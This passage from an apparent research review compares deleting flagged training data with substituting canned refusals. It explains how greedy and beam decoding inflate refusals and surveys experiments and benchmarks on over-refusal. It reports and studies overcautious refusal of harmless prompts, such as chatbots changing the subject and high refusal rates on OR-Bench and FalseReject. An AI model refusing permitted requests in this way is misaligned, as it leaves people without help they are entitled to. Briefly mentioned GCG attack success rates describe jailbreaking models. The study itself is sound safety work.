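Deletion modestly cuts the share of sensitive prompts, from 10 to 7.6 percent, and a perfect learner would still answer the sensitive questions well. The greater problem, shown in the first column, is that deletion leaves no examples of how to respond to a harmful prompt.

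Substitution puts a refusal in each of the 8,170 flagged examples, and 3,170 of these refusals, about 39 percent, follow harmless prompts. This percentage depends on the filter and on how common harmful prompts are. With the same filter but only 1,000 harmful prompts, it would be 76 percent. The proportion of misplaced refusals should therefore be higher in ordinary conversations, where harmful prompts are rare, than in a collection of attacks.

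Suppose, for simplicity, that no original answer was a refusal. The 30 percent in the sensitive column could then arise in two ways. If the filter uses only prompts, it has flagged 3,000 particular prompts, and a perfect learner always refuses those and always answers the other 7,000. If the filter uses answers, and bad answers are equally common for every sensitive prompt, a perfect learner refuses each sensitive prompt 30 percent of the time. The training data contain the same number of refusals in both cases, but the two models would behave differently, especially with the decoding methods that many products and experiments use.

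### How decoding amplifies refusals

A language model produces probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding turns them into text. In plain sampling, the software draws each token at random according to its probability, so a model that has learned to refuse 30 percent of the time does so. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable next token instead, which can make the same model refuse every time.

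Suppose a model gives refusals a total probability of 0.30 and real answers 0.70. If every refusal opens with the same token, and no answer does, that token has a probability of 0.30. Answers can open in many ways. If the most common opening token starts a quarter of them, its probability is 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it picks the refusal's opening token and the rest of the canned sentence follows. The model then refuses every time, although it gives answers more than twice the probability of refusals.

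More generally, let *a* be the share of real answers that begin with their most common token. If no real answer begins like the refusal, greedy decoding refuses whenever

$$f>(1-f)\,a,\qquad\text{that is, whenever}\qquad f>\frac{a}{1+a}.$$

With *a* at 0.25, as in the example, the threshold is 20 percent. With *a* at 0.1, as might happen with a very open question, it is about 9 percent. This formula is again a calculation, not a published result. It implies that in the dataset above, a model trained with an answer-reading filter would, under greedy decoding, refuse all the sensitive prompts instead of 30 percent of them. It would answer every ordinary prompt, because the refusal probability there, 0.2 percent, is far below the threshold. Two thirds of its refusals would fall on harmless prompts. With a filter that reads only prompts, greedy decoding would change nothing, since the perfect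 learner's refusal probabilities are already 0 or 1.

Many chatbots sample at a reduced *temperature*, which is intermediate between the two methods. This raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature *T* below 1 favours the likelier tokens. If real answers begin in four equally common ways, each with a probability of 0.175, the refusal rate rises from 30 percent at a temperature of 1 to 42 percent at 0.5 and 79 percent at 0.2.

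Real refusals open in predictable ways. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that a few greedily decoded tokens usually reveal whether a model is refusing. They also compared greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 2.0 on seven models. For prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, an average of 91.9 percent of the samples were still coherent refusals, but 14.5 to 38.2 percent of those prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer in ten samples. A model that refuses a prompt under greedy decoding can therefore still have a real probability of answering it, though a temperature of 2.0 exaggerates that probability.

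Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models at more ordinary temperatures, from 0 to 1. He gave them 876 harmful prompts, twenty times each. For 18 to 28 percent of the prompts, the outcome changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance, though some of these changes were errors by the model that classified the responses. Outcomes were by far the least stable for prompts about copyright and the most stable for prompts about self-harm. Larsen suggests that responses vary where the boundary of harm is unclear. Training data that mix refusals with answers would produce the same pattern, but too little of these models' training data is public to check this.

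Researchers noticed a similar effect in chatbots long before modern refusals. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) observed that chatbots tended to say "I don't know" whatever the user had written, and blamed maximising the probability of the reply given the message. The usual explanation, given in the survey *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023), is that generic replies suit many contexts and so receive a high probability in all of them. A canned refusal is an extreme case, because the developer has inserted the same sentence after thousands of unrelated prompts.

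The training objective can't be the whole cause, though, because at its optimum it gives a stock reply no more than its true frequency. Much of the excess comes from searching for the most probable reply, as Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show with a simple model. Mix *N* equally likely good texts with *M* equally likely bad ones, and let ε be the proportion of bad texts. A single bad text is then more probable than any single good one whenever

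$$\varepsilon>\frac{1}{1+N/M}.$$

With 20 possible good translations of a sentence and 10 bad ones, the threshold is one third. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts for a scientific paper, it is below 10⁻²⁹, so almost any contamination makes a bad text the most probable output of a perfectly trained model. A single canned refusal is the case *M* = 1. If a question has 1,000 equally good answers, the refusal becomes the most probable response once it makes up more than about 0.1 percent of the data. At that level, sampling would still produce it only about 0.1 percent of the time.

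Yoshida and colleagues also searched for real models' most probable response to each prompt. For Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, this was a "no output" placeholder for 4.6 percent of 1,000 prompts and empty for another 16 percent. The prompts with empty results tended to be open-ended, while factual questions with one right answer more often produced a proper response.

Chatbots rarely search that thoroughly, but many older systems used *beam search*, which keeps several promising partial answers at each step and returns the most probable one it finds. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when some "translations" in the training data are just copies of the original sentence. Between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of their training pairs were copies, and the probability the model gave to the first word of a copy matched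 this rate. After about three copied words, however, the model was almost certain to continue the copy, much as the rest of a canned refusal follows from its opening. Their English–French system produced copies for 2.6 percent of sentences with greedy decoding and 3.5 percent with a beam of twenty.

The excess can be much larger. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), copies made up about 10 percent of the training data but about 50 percent of the output under beam search. With another method, which draws a pool of samples and chooses the one most like the others, copies stayed below 10 percent of the output.

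These results suggest that the wording of refusals matters as well as their number. If a developer uses many refusals with different openings, the probability of refusing is split among those openings, and none may be probable enough for greedy decoding to choose it. If the refusals share an opening but differ later, greedy decoding is still likely to choose that opening, but beam search, which compares whole sentences, should favour each refusal less. Xu and colleagues report a pattern of this kind using a beam of ten. With the same weight on altered examples, their fixed sentence made up 83.4 percent of replies to remarks from Reddit, while a template with a changing topic made up 49.1 percent. The two replies also differ in meaning and length, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

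A developer can avoid the competition between openings. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, began every training answer with one of two markers, one for refusals and the other for ordinary answers. In the earlier example, the refusal marker would have a probability of 0.30 and the other 0.70, so the model would answer under greedy decoding. The developer can also choose the probability above which the model refuses, and can change it later without retraining. Jain and colleagues caution that the learned probability may not exactly match the true rate.

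### Giving refusals more or less weight

Instead of choosing between deletion and substitution, a developer can count each substituted refusal *w* times in the loss, or sample it *w* times as often. A perfect learner then refuses prompt *x* with probability

$$\frac{w f(x)}{w f(x)+1-f(x)}.$$

This is a special case of a known rule for adjusting a classifier's probabilities when class frequencies change, with refusals and answers as the two classes. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) credits the general formula to Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) and notes that a similar two-class formula appears in a theorem by Elkan (2001). A weight of 1 is ordinary substitution, and a weight of 0 is deletion.

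| Weight *w* | 0.2% flagged | 30% flagged | 90% flagged | 100% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 4% | 47% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 18% | 82% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 56% | 96% | 100% |

The last column never changes, because the model refuses at any weight above zero when a prompt has only refusals in the training data. A small weight can therefore reduce refusals of partly flagged prompts while the model still refuses the ones that the filter always flags. But if the prompts in the 90 percent column are harmful and the filter missed their remaining answers, a weight of 0.1 makes the model comply with them more than half the time.

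Greedy decoding makes the effect of *w* abrupt. In the example where the most common real opening has a probability of 0.175, the model always refuses if *w* is above 0.58 and never refuses if it is below. Because the threshold varies by prompt, overall refusals would still rise fairly smoothly as *w* increases.

Weights above 1 are known to make models overestimate the probability of the rare class. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reports this effect in a review of methods that make rare classes more common in training data. It cites experiments by Goorbergh and colleagues in which models trained with these methods ranked cases no better than models trained on unchanged data. The methods also balanced false positives and false negatives no better than moving the decision threshold did. A developer who wants fewer missed refusals might therefore do better to leave the data unchanged and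 adjust a threshold like the one in *Refusal Tokens*.

The weighting formula may also fail in heavily trained networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights have a strong effect early in training, but that in standard networks the effect fades after enough passes through the data for most weight ratios between 1:256 and 256:1. When a network can already fit every example, fitting one better rarely requires fitting another worse.

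### Where real models depart from the ideal

A perfect learner sees each prompt many times with different answers, but most real prompts appear once with a single answer. A model can't observe a prompt's flagged share from one example, so it has to estimate the share from prompts that it represents similarly. If the filter reads only prompts and the model can't distinguish the 3,000 flagged sensitive prompts in the worked example from the other 7,000, it will learn a refusal probability of about 0.30 for them all. The model may then refuse all 10,000 under greedy decoding, which a perfect learner would not do.

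Ordinary training can teach models frequencies reasonably well when they see repeated samples. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) found that twelve models were bad at producing random numbers from stated probability distributions. They then trained the models on numbers drawn from the right distributions, using the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning, and the typical error on unfamiliar distributions fell by a factor of two to four. But each prompt appeared with 16 fresh samples in each of two passes through the data, far more repetition than a filtered set of conversations provides.

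Other studies disagree about the direction of the remaining error. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) finds that several open models' continuations of a text vary less than those in their training data. Ott and colleagues found that translation models spread their probability too thinly over possible sentences. If a model's real answers vary less than those in the data, their common openings are more probable, so greedy decoding is less likely to produce a refusal. More varied answers have the opposite effect.

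Greedy decoding does not necessarily amplify refusals in a model that has memorised its training set. The animal classifier chose the likelier label for every picture, as greedy decoding would. Because 70 percent of the training cats were labelled "animal", a perfect learner making the same choice would have called every cat an animal. The network instead behaved as if it were sampling from the training labels. A language model fine-tuned for many passes over a small dataset might likewise refuse about 30 percent of sensitive prompts under greedy decoding.

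Real models also begin fine-tuning with habits from pretraining. When deletion leaves no example of a harmful prompt, the model's response depends on those habits and on how it generalizes from other prompts, and the formulas include neither. Even a model that ends up with sensible refusal rates may not have them earlier in training. In an experiment described in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, about 5 percent of the training examples were refusals, all paired with toxic prompts. Yet the probability of refusing a request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10 percent during the early and middle stages of training. A perfect learner's probability of refusing that request would have been near zero, so a developer who stops training too soon could release a model that refuses more than its data justify.

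### Predictions that experiments can test

Researchers can test the theory without generating thousands of complete answers. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a method from Arditi and colleagues that adds up the probabilities of common refusal openings at the first token, which gives a quick estimate of how likely a model is to refuse. With such a measure, and with the filter's verdicts on the original data, they could check the following predictions:

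- After substitution, refusal rates across subjects should follow the filter's flagged shares, even on subjects where human annotators consider the prompts harmless. Refusals on subjects that the filter never flags must come from generalization or from habits the model already had.
- When two models trained on the same data, one with deletion and one with substitution, both answer a prompt, their answers should be similar in content and quality.
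- Across many samples of the same prompt, a filter that reads only prompts should produce refusals nearly always or nearly never. A filter that reads answers should produce more intermediate rates.
- Where the flagged share is moderate, greedy decoding should refuse more often than sampling. The gap should be widest for open-ended questions and for a single canned refusal.
- Lowering the weight on refusals should reduce refusals of partly flagged prompts long before it affects prompts that the filter always flags.
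- On prompts that the filter always flags, models with different pretraining should differ more after deletion than after substitution.

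## Experiments that compare deletion with substitution

Few researchers have deleted flagged data for one model and replaced the same data with refusals for another. Xu and colleagues did so in 2020, with chatbots far weaker than today's. Most later experiments compare deletion with something richer than a canned refusal, or test whether deletion makes later refusal training easier or harder. Their findings about deletion conflict, largely because researchers delete different things and test the models at different stages.

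### Small chatbots trained both ways

Xu and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters, or adjustable weights, on Reddit conversations. For one model, they deleted every exchange in which the filter flagged the reply or the remark before it, which removed 30 percent of the data. For another, they deleted everything by authors who had more than 12 percent of their posts flagged. This removed 70 percent of the data but left many rude remarks by people who were usually polite.

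For the substitution model, the researchers replaced half of the flagged replies with a stock reply that proposed talking about something else. They deleted the other half so that the stock reply wouldn't take up too much of the training. If the filter flagged the same 30 percent of exchanges, about 18 percent of the remaining examples ended with the stock reply.

The team then gave each model 2,000 remarks from Reddit and counted how many of its replies a classifier flagged as offensive. They measured conversational quality on ConvAI2, a collection of friendly chats between paid participants. The score, F1, is the word overlap between a model's reply and the one a person gave. They repeated the tests after fine-tuning the models on small sets of mostly polite conversations.

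| Treatment of flagged data | Flagged replies after pretraining | F1 after pretraining | Flagged replies after fine-tuning | F1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 15.9% | 0.153 | | |
| Deleted by author | 11.1% | 0.157 | 6.4% | 0.184 |
| Deleted by exchange | 5.8% | 0.154 | 6.8% | 0.185 |
| Substituted | 0.05% | 0.072 | 13.2% | 0.187 |
| Substituted, with some stock replies in fine-tuning | | | 6.1% | 0.187 |
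| Substituted, with three times as many | | | 0.2% | 0.186 |

After pretraining, the classifier flagged only one of the substitution model's 2,000 replies. But the classifier never flags a change of subject, and the model changed the subject so often in friendly chats that its F1 was less than half that of the deletion models.

Beam search probably explains part of this. The stock reply varied only in its topic, which came from a list of 1,087. Suppose the model assigned a total probability of 1 percent to changing the subject after a friendly remark. A stock reply with any particular topic would then have a probability of about 1 in 109,000. An ordinary reply of 20 tokens, the minimum length allowed, would have a probability of about 1 in a million even if each token had a probability of one half. Beam search would therefore choose the stock reply if its opening survived the first few steps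 of the search. The model could have changed the subject constantly without having learned that friendly remarks were harmful.

Ordinary fine-tuning reversed the order. The fine-tuning conversations contained no stock replies, so the substitution model largely stopped changing the subject, and the classifier then flagged its replies about twice as often as those of the deletion models. One possible reason is that its pretraining data contained many hostile remarks, which made it more likely to produce similar ones once it stopped avoiding them. The reversal is uncertain, though, because it rests on the classifier and a single figure for each model. On a simpler measure, the share of replies containing a word from a list of offensive terms, the substitution model was still slightly better, at 0.5 percent against 0.9 percent for deletion by exchange.

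Mixing enough stock replies into the fine-tuning data reduced flagged replies to 0.2 percent and left F1 almost unchanged. Substitution therefore worked well in these small models only when the refusals continued into the last stage of training.

### Did the larger chatbots learn harm or register?

Xu and colleagues also built chatbots with 2.7 billion parameters. One had the stock replies in its training data from the start of pretraining. Another was an existing chatbot whose training included them only in fine-tuning. Because of the cost, the researchers tried deletion only on the smaller models, so the results for the larger ones show the effect of substitution but not how it compares with deletion.

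| 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot | Stock replies to Reddit remarks | Stock replies in ConvAI2 chats | Acceptable replies in adversarial dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | | | 55.0% |
| Substitution in fine-tuning only | 66.1% | 0.2% | 75.6% |
| Substitution from scratch | 97.2% | 0.4% | 68.3% |
| Unmodified, with the filter running alongside | | | 87.2% |

The adversarial test used 180 dialogues in which people had tried to goad a chatbot into saying something offensive. Each model wrote the next reply, and three people judged it.

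The model trained from scratch changed the subject after 97.2 percent of Reddit remarks, although the filter had flagged only about 30 percent of Reddit exchanges. It almost never did so in ConvAI2's friendly chats. In the adversarial dialogues, the judges rejected nearly a third of its replies, so it often failed to change the subject when it needed to. If it had learned to recognise harm, it should have given the stock reply to hostile remarks wherever they appeared.

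The model may instead have learned *register*, the style of language used in a particular setting. In pretraining, the stock replies came after Reddit remarks, while the fine-tuning conversations were mostly polite chats with ordinary replies. A model could fit both datasets by changing the subject whenever a remark sounded like Reddit. That rule fails when someone says something hostile in the style of a friendly chat, as many of the adversarial speakers did.

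This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Beam search may have inflated the 97.2 percent result, so the figure doesn't prove that the model couldn't tell hostile Reddit remarks from harmless ones. The adversarial dialogues were also hard, because Xu and colleagues had encouraged people to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead of swearing.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the unmodified chatbot gave acceptable replies 87.2 percent of the time when paired with the same filter. But the filter had access to the chatbot's finished reply, an advantage that a model with built-in refusals lacks.

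The chatbot that saw the stock replies only in fine-tuning did somewhat better than the one trained from scratch, but the gap was about 13 of the 180 dialogues and could be chance. In at least one case, it seemed to respond to meaning. When someone said "Women belong in the home," which contains no rude words, it suggested talking about Piccadilly Circus, while the unmodified chatbot replied, "They sure do." Testing this properly would require many remarks that are polite but harmful and many that are coarse but harmless.

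People found these chatbots about as engaging as the original, but the conversations they rated were friendly, and in them both models trained to change the subject did so 0.0 percent of the time. The ratings are therefore little evidence of how the chatbots would treat someone who wanted to discuss a sensitive subject.

### The same examples, deleted or rewritten

Fine-tuning allows a cleaner comparison because it takes little enough compute to repeat many times, changing one thing between runs. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, deleted a set of examples in one training run, rewrote the answers to the same prompts in another, and kept the data order and training settings fixed. They mainly studied abstention, in which a model declines a question that has no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. The reason for declining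 is not harm, but the training works the same way, and they report the same contrast between deletion and rewriting for safety refusals.

The team first used *influence functions* to find the training examples that seemed to encourage abstention most and those that seemed to discourage it most. These functions estimate how a slight change in the weight of one training example would alter a model's behaviour. One of the discouraging examples was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original answer compared them confidently. Each intervention changed 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning data.

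Deleting the examples that discouraged abstention had weak and inconsistent effects across four models with one to seven billion parameters, and sometimes reduced abstention when it should have increased it. Doubling the weight of the examples that encouraged abstention was no more reliable. But when the researchers replaced the selected answers with abstentions drawn from a pool of differently worded sentences, all four models abstained more. Replacing them with answers that discouraged abstention had the opposite effect. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect than rewriting the selected ones.

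The loss formula may explain why deletion did so little. For each token in a training answer, the training algorithm raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. If *p* is 0.9 for a token in an ordinary answer, this factor is only 0.1, so deleting the example removes only a small increase. If *p* is 0.01 for the first token of a refusal, the factor is 0.99, about ten times as large. Substituted refusals can therefore change a model quickly even when they are rare, which is useful if they are paired with the right prompts but harmful otherwise.

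Rewriting the encouraging examples often made abstention jump early in training and then decline, while rewriting the discouraging ones tended to make it grow more slowly and for longer, though one of the four models did not fit this pattern. The team's main measure counted only how often a model abstained on unanswerable questions, so a model that abstained on everything would get a perfect score. However, they report that the changes stayed concentrated on relevant questions and didn't damage the models' general abilities.

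### Refusals in pretraining

Maini and colleagues compared several ways of treating harmful web pages in the pretraining data of models with 1.7 billion parameters. They then gave every model the same safety fine-tuning, which included refusals, and afterwards almost none of the models complied with harmful requests. To test how well this training would last, the researchers fine-tuned the models again on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. They then measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with.

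| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% | |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Also rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| Also refusal dialogues made from pages scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Also moral education, which explains the harm in article form | 20.0% | −5.1 points |

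Deletion alone made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests after the mathematics training. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on unsafe material can't learn how to respond to it. That can't be literally true of their models, because safety fine-tuning included harmful requests for all of them, but a few examples late in training may not make up for hundreds of billions of tokens without any.

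The closest comparison of deletion with substitution is between two models trained without the worst pages. The one trained on refusals made from those pages complied 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.6 percent for the other. Canned refusals might not have worked as well, because these refusals included reasons specific to each request. They also added conversational text that the other model's training data lacked.

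Each step kept the data added before it, so the table can't show what each kind of data would have done alone or in a different order. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but its 5.1-point improvement was the smallest of the three additions. It was added last, when there was less left to improve.

They are also inconsistent about over-refusal. In their introduction they admit a modest loss of helpfulness, but they found no such loss when they tested their models on 300 harmless requests from PHTest, a set of questions on controversial or harmful-sounding subjects.

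Sam and colleagues used the same data sources to study timing. They pretrained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the refusals and rewritten pages at the start, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or never. Until that point, each model trained only on pages scored as safe, so the model that never received refusals or rewritten pages is a case of deletion alone.

With ordinary sampling, the model trained with deletion alone was the least safe of the four immediately after pretraining. The safest were those whose training introduced the new data after 20 or 60 percent of the tokens, and the pattern was similar after safety fine-tuning. After further training on mathematics, the model whose training introduced the data at 20 percent did best.

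The models that started earlier also saw more refusals and rewritten pages. A model that started 60 percent of the way through pretraining had 240 billion tokens left, against 600 billion for one that started at the beginning. But quantity alone doesn't explain the results, because with ordinary sampling the earliest start did not produce the safest model. Sam and colleagues speculate that a model benefits from learning how language works before it learns what to refuse. The earliest start was best, however, when they used a decoding method that relies on warning tags in the training data to avoid risky continuations.

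With ordinary sampling, GCG attacks worked about equally well whichever starting time the researchers chose. GCG is an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request.

Sam and colleagues also tested the models on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests. Models trained on refusals from the start or after 20 percent of pretraining complied slightly more often than those trained on them later or never. This is surprising if refusals in the data cause over-refusal, but it is compatible with *Beyond Safe Data*, which reports that SafeLM, Maini and colleagues' model, needlessly refused Alpaca requests. The models Sam and colleagues compared had all been through the same safety fine-tuning, so all of them may have refused too much, with the model trained by deletion alone refusing slightly more than the rest.

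Deletion may also have kept the models from learning some facts. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model trained on the new data from the start answered 12.7 percent of questions correctly, against 6.0 percent for the model trained with deletion alone. The average over seven tests differed much less, at 37.2 and 36.1 percent. The rewritten pages probably explain more of the difference than the refusals do, since a refusal conveys few facts. Sam and colleagues always introduced the two together, so their effects can't be separated in these results.

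### Deleting toxic language and deleting medical knowledge

A developer who deletes harmful text can still add refusals later, and two experiments had opposite results on whether deletion makes the model easier or harder to train.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the data, while the amount of C4 text stayed the same.

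The team then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and used an automated rater to score their responses from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores on ToxiGen, a set of benign and hateful statements about minority groups and people with disabilities.

| Method used after pretraining | Toxicity with no 4chan data | Toxicity with 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
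| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

*Steering* shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes, in this case away from toxicity. The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it before any correction, but less toxic after every correction. The benefit under steering began to shrink once 4chan made up more than about 10 percent of the training data.

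Li and colleagues attribute this to how a model represents toxicity. If the training data contain few toxic examples, the model may store the concept in a form that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so that suppressing toxicity disturbs them too. They demonstrated the effect in a tiny model that stored twelve patterns in four dimensions. When one pattern was rare in training, its representation overlapped more with another's, and the overlap fell as they added examples. They also trained simple classifiers to detect toxic statements from the language models' internal activity. On average, these classifiers were slightly but significantly more accurate in a model trained with 4chan data.

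The size of the advantage depends heavily on the method. It was less than two points for ordinary fine-tuning, which is the closest of these methods to refusal substitution but used general instructions and answers rather than refusals. Strong steering worked far better, but it also damaged general language prediction more in the 4chan model than in the clean one. Without steering, GCG attacks succeeded against the two models at similar rates, 82 and 80 percent. Strong steering reduced the rate to 38.5 percent for the 4chan model and 46 percent for the clean one.

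Deletion had a different effect in the experiment of Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical knowledge from pretraining data, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that their models were too small to acquire. They tried three methods:

- *Document filtering* deletes every document that a classifier considers medical.
- *Loss masking* leaves medical words in place for the model to read but does not train it to predict them.
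- *Token removal* goes further and replaces each medical word with a blank marker.

None of this taught the models to decline medical questions. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The researchers then fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions in one sentence and answer Alpaca requests normally.

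On new medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered data, but it did not refuse harmless Alpaca requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused Alpaca requests almost as often as medical questions.

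The results therefore show an advantage for token removal, not for deletion in general. Of the three methods, document filtering is the closest to deleting whole flagged examples, and it gave the worst result. It is also the least precise. The classifier marked 18 percent of documents as medical, but about half the words in those documents were not medical, and many of the other documents contained a few medical words. This imprecision may have made it harder for the model to tell the two kinds of question apart. The problem was smaller when the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, since the model trained with document filtering then refused few Alpaca requests.

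### Why the results differ

Rathi and Radford suggest why they disagree with the work on toxicity. After token removal, medical questions contain many words the model never learned to use, so it can learn to refuse questions that contain unfamiliar words. Toxic sentences, by contrast, mostly combine ordinary words in hostile ways. Deleting them leaves the words familiar but removes the examples that would show the model which combinations are hostile.

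The researchers found further support for this when they trained simple classifiers on their models' internal activity. The filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered one, but after token removal they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model that has lost a whole subject can learn to refuse the subject, but it will struggle to refuse only the dangerous questions within it. This is a serious drawback for a developer who wants a model to answer questions about vaccines but refuse questions about making a virus more infectious.

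The experiments also measure different kinds of harm. Xu et al. and Li et al. measured offensive language, which deletion reduced before any further training. Maini et al. and Sam et al. measured compliance with harmful requests, and deletion alone did badly. Clean text gives a model fewer insults to imitate, but it contains many helpful answers and few refusals. Training on it may therefore make a model less offensive without making it less likely to comply with harmful requests.

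Later training can hide or reveal these differences. Safety fine-tuning gives every model examples of how to respond to harmful prompts, which are the main thing missing after deletion. That is why Maini and colleagues' models looked almost equally safe at first and diverged only after further training on mathematics. The chatbots of 2020 had no separate safety training, so the choice between deletion and substitution affected their responses immediately.

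Over-refusal was severe in the early chatbots but slight or absent in most of the later tests. The choice of prompts is a likely reason. Xu and colleagues' filter put stock replies after some innocent remarks, whereas Maini and colleagues used refusals that varied in wording and nearly always followed requests written to be harmful. The later results therefore don't show that a developer could safely put a stock refusal after every prompt that a filter flags.

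## How much models over-refuse, and how it is measured

Measured rates of over-refusal depend heavily on the test. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave several sets of harmless prompts to Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. It refused 5.2 percent of one set and 67.2 percent of another. The people who built the two sets chose their prompts in very different ways.

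### How the tests choose their prompts

The 5.2 percent comes from XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. They wrote 250 harmless prompts by hand, many built around a word with an innocent second meaning, such as "kill" in a question about computer processes. XSTest also has 200 harmful prompts that closely resemble the harmless ones, including one that asks for reasons to let partners decide things for pregnant women. Without these, a model could get a perfect score by answering everything. Llama 3 refused all 200 harmful prompts, so on prompts of this kind it can usually tell harmful from harmless.

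Hand-written tests tend to be small, though. Llama 3's 5.2 percent represents 13 refused prompts. Allowing only for chance, the true rate for similar prompts could be between about 3 and 9 percent.

In 2024, Cui and colleagues used a language model to write a much larger test, OR-Bench. Its 80,000 prompts sound harmful but are not. One asks for help with a website that hosts debatable content and promotes free speech. The test includes a hard subset of 1,319 prompts that several strong models had refused. Qi and colleagues' 67.2 percent almost certainly comes from this subset, because their OR-Bench percentages all match whole numbers of refusals out of 1,319. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found that the same model refused 11.1 percent of OR-Bench prompts, apparently on the full set.

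In 2024, An and colleagues published PHTest, a set of 3,260 machine-written prompts. They give "how to kill a mosquito" as an example of a harmless prompt that sounds harmful. They also label some prompts controversial, meaning neither clearly harmful nor clearly safe.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used several language models to make harder prompts for *FalseReject*. One model extracted the people, places, objects and ideas from harmful prompts, and a second used them to write a prompt that sounded harmful but was not. A third judged whether the prompt was unsafe, and the second model revised it in response. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a pool refused it and a final model confirmed that it was harmless. This produced about 15,000 training prompts and a test set of 1,100 prompts, which human annotators checked. Zhang and colleagues also compared the datasets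 by running the same group of models on each.

| Dataset | Harmless prompts | Written by | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | People | 12.1% |
| PHTest | 3,260 | Language model | 14.0% |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | Language model | 6.2% |
| FalseReject | 16,000 | Language models | 40.5% |

Refusal rates on FalseReject are high partly because the benchmark leaves out every prompt that all the models in its pool answered. It is therefore useful for revealing differences between models but useless for estimating how often an ordinary user gets a needless refusal. If one request in 200 resembled the hard OR-Bench prompts and a model refused two thirds of those, they would cause a needless refusal in only about one request in 300.

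Testing models on harmless prompts that earlier models refused can also make a new model look better than it is. Different models may refuse different harmless prompts, so a new model could refuse fewer of the chosen prompts than the earlier models did, even if it refused just as many harmless prompts overall.

Test prompts can also leak into training data. XSTest has been public since 2023, and a developer who trains on its prompts, or on close paraphrases, could get a low refusal rate on it without making the model better at handling new prompts. A gap like Llama 3's between XSTest and OR-Bench could come from leakage or from OR-Bench being a harder test. FalseReject has a milder version of the problem because its training and test prompts come from the same procedure. A model that does better on the test prompts after training on the others may have learned only to handle prompts of that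 style.

### What counts as a refusal

Many studies have searched each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any match as a refusal. This works well when refusals use stock wording. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72 percent of 144 unexplained refusals by GPT-4o, released in 2024, had identical wording. Llama 3.1 8B had its own stock sentence. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons, so a fixed list of phrases will miss more of their refusals. Over-refusal could then appear to fall only because refusals have become harder to recognise.

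Keyword matching also makes the opposite mistake, counting helpful responses as refusals. A response may open with "I'm sorry to hear that" and then give all the help the user wanted.

Recent studies mostly use a language model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that its labels closely matched those of human annotators. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judges from different model families label each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The two sets of labels gave very similar over-refusal rates but substantially different rates of harmful compliance. Outright refusals seem easier to recognise than harmful compliance, though both judges could be wrong even where they agree.

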